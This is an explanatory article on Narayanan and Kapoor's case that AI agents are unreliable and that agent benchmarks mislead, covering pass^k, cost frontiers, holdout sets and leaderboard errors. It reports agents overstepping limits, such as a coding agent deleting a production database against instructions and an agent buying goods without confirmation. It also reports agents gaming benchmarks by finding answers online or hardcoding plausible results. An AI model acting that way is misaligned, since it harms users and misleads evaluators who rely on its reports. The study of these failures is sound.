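# Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case that AI agents are overhyped and unreliable

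## What Narayanan and Kapoor claim, and why reliability would hold back deployment

In an AI agent, a language model decides which steps to take and acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, with limited supervision. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers and make purchases. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that test scores overstate how ready these agents are for real work, and that unreliability holds them back more than lack of ability.

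Narayanan is a professor at Princeton University, where he directs the Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor is his doctoral student. Together they wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and a newsletter of the same name. In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they were shifting their focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. The newsletter has more than 75,000 readers, according to the conference entry for Narayanan's 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*

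*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is Narayanan and Kapoor's main study of the subject, with Narayanan as senior author. It opens with three incidents. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, bought eggs for $31.43 without first getting the user's confirmation, as it was supposed to. In 2024 a journalist reported that New York City's official chatbot was giving businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues write that internal assessments had judged all three systems capable.

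The incidents show how serious a failure can be, but not how often agents fail, because none comes with a count of successful runs. The New York chatbot also only loosely counts as an "agent", because it answered questions and took no action of its own.

### The claim and its terms

A language model alone only produces text. Its scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that let it act. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's Claude models work as coding agents. Kapoor, Ströbl and colleagues (2024), in *New paper: AI agents that matter*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic when its environment and goals are more complex, when it needs less supervision, and when the model, rather than a fixed program, has more control over the order of steps.

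Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. Reliability, by contrast, is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves. Consistency is whether a second run ends like the first, robustness is whether the agent can handle a reworded request, predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its success rate, and safety is how bad its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues break these four dimensions into twelve metrics. They use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what agents can do at least sometimes and what people can trust them to do each time.

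Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than the slogan that agents are overhyped. In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, the February 2026 post introducing the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that reliability lags capability and will remain a barrier to deployment unless developers work on it separately from accuracy. This conditional forecast leaves open that agents could become reliable if someone made the effort. The 2024 post said it was "too early to tell" whether agents were all hype, and partly blamed researchers' own loose evaluations for overoptimism.

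Narayanan said in *What will be left for us to work on?* in July 2026 that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics" and regard AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### Repeated attempts and long tasks

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. The chance that all k succeed is p^k, or pass^k. With p at 90% and five attempts, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%. An agent that is nearly perfect for someone who can pick the best of five tries can therefore be poor for someone who needs all five to work.

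An accuracy score does not settle which of these numbers matters, and it does not even fix what they are. Narayanan asked his keynote audience to think about an agent with 70% accuracy. It might succeed every time on 70% of tasks and never on the rest, in which case a company can deploy it on the tasks it handles. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on everything, which Narayanan called "pretty useless" for deployment. The sums come out very differently:

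| Agent with 70% accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 70% of tasks, never on the others | 70% | 70% |
| Succeeds 70% of the time on every task | 99.8% | 17% |

Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his group had looked into made the distinction. The distinction also matters for the 90% agent, whose pass^5 is 59% only in the worst case, when the risk of failure is the same on every task. If the failures cluster on a few hard tasks, pass^5 can be as high as 90%.

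Reliability also falls as tasks get longer. If a job takes twenty steps and each goes right 99% of the time, the whole job goes right 82% of the time. To complete the job correctly 99% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. The 2024 post described a flight-booking agent that makes dozens of calls to a language model, each with an independent 2% chance of error. At fifty calls, only 36% of bookings would be correct.

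All of this assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, and the second assumption is increasingly wrong. An agent that runs its own code, sees an error message and fixes the bug has made a mistake without failing the task. If an agent fixes nine out of ten of its errors, a 1% error rate per step becomes 0.1%, and the twenty-step job succeeds 98% of the time. Writing about a Google demonstration in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that there was "mounting evidence" of agents working on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, which would be close to impossible if errors simply multiplied.

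Errors can be linked across steps or across retries. A misreading at the second step can spoil every later one, and an agent with a blind spot will make the same mistake on each retry. Rabanser and colleagues separate errors that a retry can fix from persistent ones, and leave how errors grow over long runs to future research. Khanal's *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models on long tasks, also concludes that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate dimension.

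However persistent an agent is, it can recover from an error only if it notices the error and the error is reversible. If it deletes a database that has no backup, noticing quickly doesn't help. Multiplying per-step success rates is therefore a weak argument against long tasks in general, but a better one against long tasks with even a few irreversible steps.

### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish invention (new AI methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process through which use spreads). Each has its own speed limits, so rapid improvement in models does not produce equally rapid economic change.

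Narayanan and Kapoor expand this sequence into four stages for AI. The examples below come from software engineering, and the measures come from Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models | Benchmarks |
| Products and applications | AI code editors, coding agents | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a tool |
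| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps with AI | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic indicators |

Reliability belongs to the second stage, where developers turn a capability into a product. The capability-reliability gap is the difference between a model that can book a flight and a booking service that people can leave to run unsupervised.

The essay also explains why the gap closes slowly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand. Booking travel and serving customers are much less dangerous than driving, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue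 that errors in these tasks are still serious enough to prevent agents from learning freely on real customers. In their view, unreliability both deters buyers and slows the collection of the experience agents need to become reliable.

The general thesis that economic change will be slow does not depend on agents being unreliable, though. Factories took about 40 years to reorganize around electric power, and Narayanan does not attribute the delay to unreliable electricity. Owners had first tried to replace steam engines with electric ones and keep everything else the same. If agents became perfectly reliable next year, he would still expect the adaptation stage to take decades. So slow economic change is poor evidence for the reliability argument in particular, since the thesis predicts it even if agents are reliable.

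### Automation and augmentation

An agent needs to be more reliable when its output takes effect directly (automation) than when a person reviews it first (augmentation). Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

A rough calculation shows why, assuming review catches every failure. At 90% success, one run in ten fails, so reviewing every run saves money if a failure costs more than ten times as much as a check. At 99.9%, a failure has to cost more than a thousand times as much. So the more a mistake costs, the more reliable an agent has to be before its work can go unreviewed.

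Narayanan and Kapoor think coding assistants spread early because their mistakes do little harm. A programmer who reads a bad suggestion deletes it and loses a few seconds. Narayanan made a similar point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk. He said that research agents had been more useful than shopping agents because they produce text for someone to read and take no costly actions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case where an error had more serious consequences. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and made the airline pay damages.

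The explanation is persuasive, but the same type of product can be used for either augmentation or automation. Replit's agent was a coding tool, and it deleted the database before anyone could review the command. As coding agents take on longer jobs, people review less of each one, and a tool that began as augmentation can become automation without anyone deciding that it should. Narayanan's rule of thumb avoids this problem by describing how an agent is used. He said in the keynote that, for now, an agent can be only two of three things: general-purpose, deployed where stakes are high, and automated.

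### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues raise the objection that reliability is just capability that has not finished improving, so it needs no separate work. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and it could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. They grant that the objection is correct for a perfect agent but call it "practically vacuous" for anything less. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with equal accuracy can also differ greatly in how predictable their failures are.

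Part of this reply is weaker than it looks. A firm that wants refunds processed has a fixed task, and accuracy on that task can keep rising even if researchers write harder benchmarks. As accuracy rises, the room for inconsistency shrinks. At 70% accuracy, pass^5 can lie anywhere between 17% and 70%, while at 99% it has to lie between 95% and 99%. As applied to consistency, then, the objection gets stronger as models improve.

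It weakens the case much less when it comes to the severity of failures. Wiping a database in one run out of a thousand is a different problem from misnaming a folder that often, but the two failures lower accuracy equally. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that reliability would stop mattering for autonomous, high-stakes work once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there, but say they could be wrong about this. The threshold is a judgment rather than an experimental result, but it makes the disagreement more concrete.

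Another objection concerns the slow feedback loop. *Lab vs. Life*, a critique of the 2025 essay, suggests that an AI system that becomes extremely good at tasks like coding might acquire general skills, and so advance elsewhere without much real-world feedback. The essay partly answers this by arguing that much of what an organization knows is tacit, so no model can learn it by reading, however skilled it is. That seems right for a hospital's unwritten routines but less convincing for travel booking. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critique, accepts that the capability-reliability gap exists but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use points like it to play down AI's impact.

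Unreliability also does not hold everyone back. Replying to the journalist Derek Thompson in May 2026, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology conceded that an attacker can cause harm without any slow process of organizational adoption. Someone who can easily try a break-in a hundred times needs an agent likely to succeed at least once (a high pass@k), even if it is very unlikely to succeed every time (a low pass^k).

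### Personal agents in late 2026

Consumers have meanwhile taken up agents that do roughly what Operator did when it bought the eggs. CNA (October 2026), in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, reported Mark Zuckerberg's statement that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. On December 2, OpenAI opened its rival agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects, according to Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*

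This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's earliest wording. In July 2024 they wrote that language models were "not reliable enough that they can be successful products" as assistants. If reliability was the obstacle, either it has improved enough for ordinary errands or millions of people tolerate the errors.

Some evidence supports the second reading. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI, so people can complain about AI and still use it. Having an account is also a weak measure of use. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in their 2025 essay with figures from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it. The Muse figure does not include how many purchases people let the agent make unwatched, or how many went wrong.

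The later version of the claim is consistent with these numbers, because Narayanan allows for general-purpose agents that run errands automatically when the stakes are low. The claim risks becoming impossible to refute if every new user counts as one more person tolerating a bad tool. But it would fairly clearly be refuted if companies let general-purpose agents move large sums or change critical records without review, over a long period, and kept using them after paying for their mistakes. Ten million consumer accounts don't meet that test, but they do make it harder to argue that unreliability keeps agents out of everyday life.

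### The position in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They chart how seriously people take AI's transformative potential against how seriously they take the bottlenecks downstream of it. In their view, many AI chief executives score high on the potential and low on the bottlenecks, while defenders of existing professions and institutions do the reverse. They intend STABL to take both seriously.

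Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capability will. They also want institutions to reform, and call resilience, society's ability to absorb harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks. They don't name reliability in any of their four stated theses. The closest they come to their older argument about it is the "growing chasm" they see between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This fits the older argument because when answers are easy to check accurately, one good attempt can be picked out of many, and the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

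Self-driving cars show how far the emphasis has moved. The April 2025 essay used them as its main example of a technology that the capability-reliability gap had delayed for two decades. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues describe the cars as safer than human drivers and cite continuing resistance to them as an example of people defending the status quo at the expense of progress.

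## How agent benchmarks mislead: cost, shortcuts and irreproducible results

Narayanan and Kapoor's main critique of agent benchmarks is *AI Agents That Matter* by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. In the paper, they argued that agent benchmarks rewarded needless expense, allowed shortcuts and produced results that other researchers often could not reproduce. In the 2024 post introducing the paper, they recalled that they had already called the evaluation of language models a minefield. The agents they tested ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3, so the scores are now out of date. Researchers have since fixed some of the flaws, but others have turned up in the group's own later work.

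### Accuracy from repeated attempts

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. Nearly all come with example tests that an agent may run, and separate hidden tests determine the score. If a program fails the example tests, the agent can discard it and use the model to generate another. A language model's answers vary, so a later attempt may pass without any improvement to the agent's design. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

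They built three baselines to find out how much published progress came from this effect. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature setting from 0 to 0.5, which makes the model's answers more random. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the example tests fail, ending with GPT-4. They ran these baselines five times each, alongside three published agents: LDB, which debugs its programs step by step; Reflexion, which has the model criticize its failed attempts; and LATS, which searches through a tree of alternative programs.

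| Agent | Mean accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB, GPT-4 throughout | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best complex agent within the margin of error. Reflexion cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues say LDB also cost over 50% more, which is true when LDB uses only GPT-4. But with GPT-3.5 as the debugger, LDB cost slightly less than warming and was about two points less accurate.

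The baselines also show the limits of retrying. A single GPT-4 attempt missed about 17 problems on average, and warming recovered only about six of them. If failures had been independent, five attempts would have solved almost every problem. Escalation did worse than GPT-4 alone because the cheaper models sometimes wrote programs that passed the example tests, which ended the process before it reached GPT-4, but then failed the hidden tests. Retrying therefore depends on an accurate check for when to stop, which an agent booking a flight usually doesn't have.

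### The Pareto frontier

Because anyone can raise accuracy this way by spending more, Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to plot accuracy against cost. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no rival is both cheaper and more accurate. They use a slightly stricter version, since a developer can combine two agents by sending each task to one of them at random. Sending 88% of the HumanEval problems to warming and the rest to escalation would solve about 92% of all the problems for about $2.19, the same cost as the cheaper version of LDB. That version of LDB is therefore not on the frontier, even though no single agent beats it on both cost and accuracy.

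Developers can also optimize for cost and accuracy together. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles. They started from DSPy, a framework that improves an agent by adding up to eight worked examples to its prompts. The examples raise accuracy, but the developer pays to process them with every question. Kapoor and colleagues searched for a selection of examples and settings that kept accuracy high and prompts short.

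With GPT-3.5, the cost per question fell by 53% at similar accuracy. With Llama-3-70B, it fell by 41%, and accuracy was 60%, compared with 62% for DSPy's defaults. The search cost $3 to $4, and the savings over DSPy's simplest method covered that after about 1,300 questions.

Some leaderboards now report cost. On a 2026 leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI, which tests whether agents keep code clean as a project grows, Opus 5.5 at medium effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort both fully solve 14.29% of the stages, but Opus 5.5 costs $0.99 a stage and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $3.84. A ranking by accuracy alone would hide that difference. However, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, lacks the detail needed to track the cost of each run.

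### Tests for developers and tests for buyers

Buyers need prices in dollars, though researchers comparing models have good reason to avoid them, because prices change and large companies can charge less. Kapoor and colleagues criticize Mistral, a French AI company, for using the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) as a stand-in for cost. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

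A benchmark's format can mislead buyers too. In NovelQA, a tester gives a model a whole novel and asks all the questions about it at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with retrieval, in which software finds ten relevant passages for each question and the model reads only those. Both methods answered about 68% of questions correctly. Retrieval cost $52.80 and the full-novel method cost $99.80, so retrieval looked about half as expensive.

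Readers usually ask one question at a time, though, and without retrieval the model must process the whole novel again for each one. A single question about a new novel would cost about $0.05 with retrieval and $1.12 without, or about 22 times as much. Providers' discounts for recently processed text (caching) would narrow the gap for someone asking several questions in a row. The costs on the group's own *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard don't account for caching.

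Agents with the same score and price can still solve different tasks. Snorkel AI (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied on its Senior SWE-Bench with 33 solved tasks each. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one. A buyer whose work resembles one part of the benchmark would therefore learn little from the tie about which model to choose.

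### Shortcuts and holdout sets

Agent benchmarks often have only a few hundred tasks, so developers can tune an agent to those specific ones, deliberately or not. In principle, a table of stored answers could score 100%. The standard protection is a holdout set, test tasks that developers never see. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the holdout tasks must differ from the ones its developers can see.

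| What the benchmark tests | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as a redesigned website | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

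Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks passed, even counting those whose designers had only planned a suitable holdout. Seven had no holdout and no plan for one. The count depends partly on guesses by Kapoor and colleagues, because many designers had not said how general their benchmark was supposed to be.

WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The leading agent in 2024, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the tasks in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. If Reddit changed its address structure, this procedure would fail, while an agent that looked for a link on the page might still succeed. Kapoor and colleagues don't accuse the developers of cheating,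 because STeP was an attempt to solve tasks known in advance. The score is misleading only as a forecast of how well an agent would handle the web in general.

In 2024 they considered this kind of tuning a much more serious problem than contamination, in which a model has seen test answers during training. That ranking now looks doubtful for coding benchmarks. OpenAI tested three models for memorized answers to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could each reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. The problems came from public code repositories, so the answers were already online.

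Benchmark designers have become more careful. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), including Kapoor, provide a checklist for judging whether a task requires the relevant ability and whether the grader can recognize a completed task. One of the failures they found was in the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some requests were impossible and the correct response was to change nothing, so an agent that returned empty answers passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that follows the checklist. Its designers isolate the agent from the test data, use a separate agent for scoring and report how much results vary between runs.

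### Why results did not reproduce

Kapoor and colleagues also reran published agents and compared their results with the original claims on HumanEval.

| System | Reported accuracy | Reproduced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LATS with GPT-4 | 94.4% | 88.0% |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 alone, as reported in the LDB paper | 75.0% | 89.6% |

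The last two rows matter most for claims about progress. LDB's developers reported a lead of almost 15 points over plain GPT-4, but the lead was only 1.4 points in the reproduction.

Some discrepancies came from using a test for language models to evaluate agents. Three HumanEval problems lack example tests, which these agents need but a language model doesn't. The LATS and Reflexion developers removed those problems, while LDB's developers wrote the missing tests. A public leaderboard then listed the results together. Developers also wrote their own grading code because existing scripts assumed a particular agent design, and this introduced new bugs. LATS's developers checked some programs against only part of the hidden tests, which inflated accuracy by about three points.

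WebArena's copy of Reddit limited how often an agent could post, so running tasks in quick succession made later ones fail. For the agent STeP, this affected 30 of 129 Reddit tasks. In one log, STeP correctly reported that the limit had stopped it from posting, and the grader recorded a success anyway.

Cost makes such errors harder to catch. The original SWE-bench has over 2,000 tasks, and the developers of one agent capped spending at $4 per task, so a full run could cost over $8,000. Few researchers can afford enough runs to estimate the margin of error. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend that for even longer tasks, benchmarks be supplemented with open-world evaluations, which study a few runs closely.

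### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The group then built the standard testing system it had found missing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, describes software that connects agents to nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The software records every call to a model, adds up the cost and runs tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts a test from weeks to hours. Testers can change the model, scaffold or benchmark separately to see what difference each makes.

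For the paper, the group did 21,730 task runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000. By October 2026 the public data covered 29,923 task runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), but many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were still missing.

The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it for seven. But an agent on the frontier isn't necessarily useful. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, Gemini 2.0 Flash never solved more than 11% of the tasks.

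The leaderboard also has a weakness that the group had criticized in 2024, since 47 of its 49 entries for *CORE-Bench Hard* each rest on a single run. With 45 tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so many neighboring agents could easily switch ranks.

Accuracy and cost don't show how an agent got its result, so Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs. Some agents had found a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and others had written plausible results directly into their code to pass tests. In airline tasks, agents sometimes charged the wrong credit card, which lowers an accuracy score no more than a harmless failure would.

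The search also exposed a mistake in the leaderboard. A scaffold from τ-bench's official repository contained test examples in its instructions. The group removed that scaffold's results in December 2025, according to the leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page. Leaked answers also affected the group's later tests on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues considered the objection that a language model reading logs also needs checking, which could lead to an endless series of checks. They replied that even imperfect log analysis is useful at a reasonable cost. The τ-bench leak supports their reply, because the accuracy scores alone had not revealed it.

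### Planning, reflection and reasoning models

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether planning, reflection and debugging helped agents write code, because nobody had properly compared these techniques with simple retries. They acknowledged that the techniques might help with problems harder than HumanEval's. Since then, companies have trained models to reason through a problem before answering, often with an adjustable level of effort.

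The leaderboard paper's abstract describes higher reasoning effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 of 36 comparisons behind that claim include ties, where accuracy stayed the same. If effort made no difference, slightly more than half of the comparisons would still be expected to show equal or lower accuracy. The high setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words of reasoning. The finding is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

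Other results from the same logs suggest that reflection helps. Agents that corrected an error midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and those that verified their work were 13% to 87% more likely. These are correlations, and they may arise because some tasks make errors easier to notice and fix. Still, the 2024 doubt concerned procedures that developers had added to older models, and it shouldn't be extended to models trained to plan and check their own work.

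The demand for a cheap baseline still applies. On Snorkel AI's code-quality leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra fully solves 16.33% of 196 stages at extra-high effort, for $3.87 each. At medium effort, with a slightly different version of the scaffold, it solves 14.80% for $1.33. The extra-high-effort run solves three more stages at almost three times the price. For the same money, a user could buy nearly three medium-effort attempts, which might do better than the one expensive attempt if there were a good way to choose between them.

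### Errors in the leaderboard itself

An outside audit in November 2026 found that standard software can also repeat the same mistake across evaluations. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recomputed parts of the leaderboard from its published logs. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, but the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold often finished with a message that did not trigger this ending. The grader therefore checked only 51% of the scaffold's conversations, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

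Grading the missing conversations raised the scaffold's accuracy from 30% to 43%, which matched a scaffold built for the benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the agent only had to leave the database unchanged, which is also how empty answers earned credit. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.

Liu also found that the software had counted some model calls twice. The error exactly doubled the recorded usage in 70 of 134 runs and left 46 correct. Because it was uneven, it can move agents on or off the Pareto frontier. Very large cost differences would remain after correction. In one web-browsing comparison, two agents with nearly equal accuracy cost $171 and $1,577. Even if only the larger figure had been doubled, that agent would still have cost more than four times as much as the other.

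The maintainers confirmed the errors within five weeks and added warnings, but had not corrected the published numbers by early November. The audit strengthens the group's argument that agent evaluation is fragile, but weakens their finding that general-purpose scaffolds are much less accurate than specialized ones, which now rests on two benchmarks instead of three.

### When benchmarks understate agents

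Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. Most leave out human help, although people using an agent can correct it as it works. In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on a set of difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Testing without feedback is appropriate for agents meant to work alone, but it can seriously underestimate an agent's value as an assistant.

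Wrong answer keys are another cause. The leaderboard's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns of known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected correct programs for lacking a detail, such as a function name, that was not in the instructions.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include passes on some broken ones. Because some tests were too lenient and others too strict, nobody can correct the score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Code that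 passes the tests may also not satisfy a project's maintainers, as the evaluation group METR concluded in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

The clearest case of a benchmark understating an agent's ability is the group's own CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In December 2025 Kapoor reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the group's scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had alerted the group to the difference and had also found grading errors. After the group checked the answers by hand and removed one impossible task, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

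| Model | Accuracy with CORE-Agent | Accuracy with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of these models with one scaffold and the worst with the other. The group had assumed that it could compare models fairly by giving them all the same scaffold, and Kapoor acknowledged that this might no longer work. He did not know whether Anthropic had trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code or whether CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had held them back.

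The grading errors had gone unnoticed partly because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the group built the benchmark. Stronger agents found valid methods that the benchmark's designers had not expected, and the automatic grader marked those solutions wrong. So a benchmark can become less accurate as agents improve, and failures on the last unsolved tasks may reflect grading errors more than the agents' limits.

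Solving CORE-Bench is still easier than reproducing science in general. The group included only papers whose code ran in under 45 minutes, and it asked agents to reproduce selected results rather than whole papers. Kapoor said the group would next open a private test set of different papers, which it had held back until an agent passed 80%.

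## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Even a flawless benchmark usually gives a buyer only an accuracy score and perhaps a cost. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability, which those numbers leave out. They posted *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* in February 2026 and published a corrected version later that year at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference.

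### Twelve metrics from safety engineering

The four dimensions of reliability come from industries where failures can kill people. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to behave the same way every time (consistency) and have manufacturers test sensors in extreme temperatures and turbulence (robustness). They also aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (safety). Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail (predictability). Rabanser and colleagues turned these ideas into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

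| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of actions that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
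| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
| Robustness | Faults, environment and wording (three metrics) | Accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
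| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence (0 to 1) and result (0 or 1) |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, over tasks that had one |

Consistency is an equal average of outcomes, actions and resources, and robustness is an average of its three metrics. For predictability the team uses only the Brier score, because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. The overall score is:

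reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Safety has a separate score, 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm). Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. For example, the second-ranked agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about half the maximum. Its safety score was still 0.97, high enough that including it would have raised the agent's overall score.

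Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit AI agents because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure or what range of requests and conditions to assume. They offer their metrics as a working substitute.

### How the team tested agents

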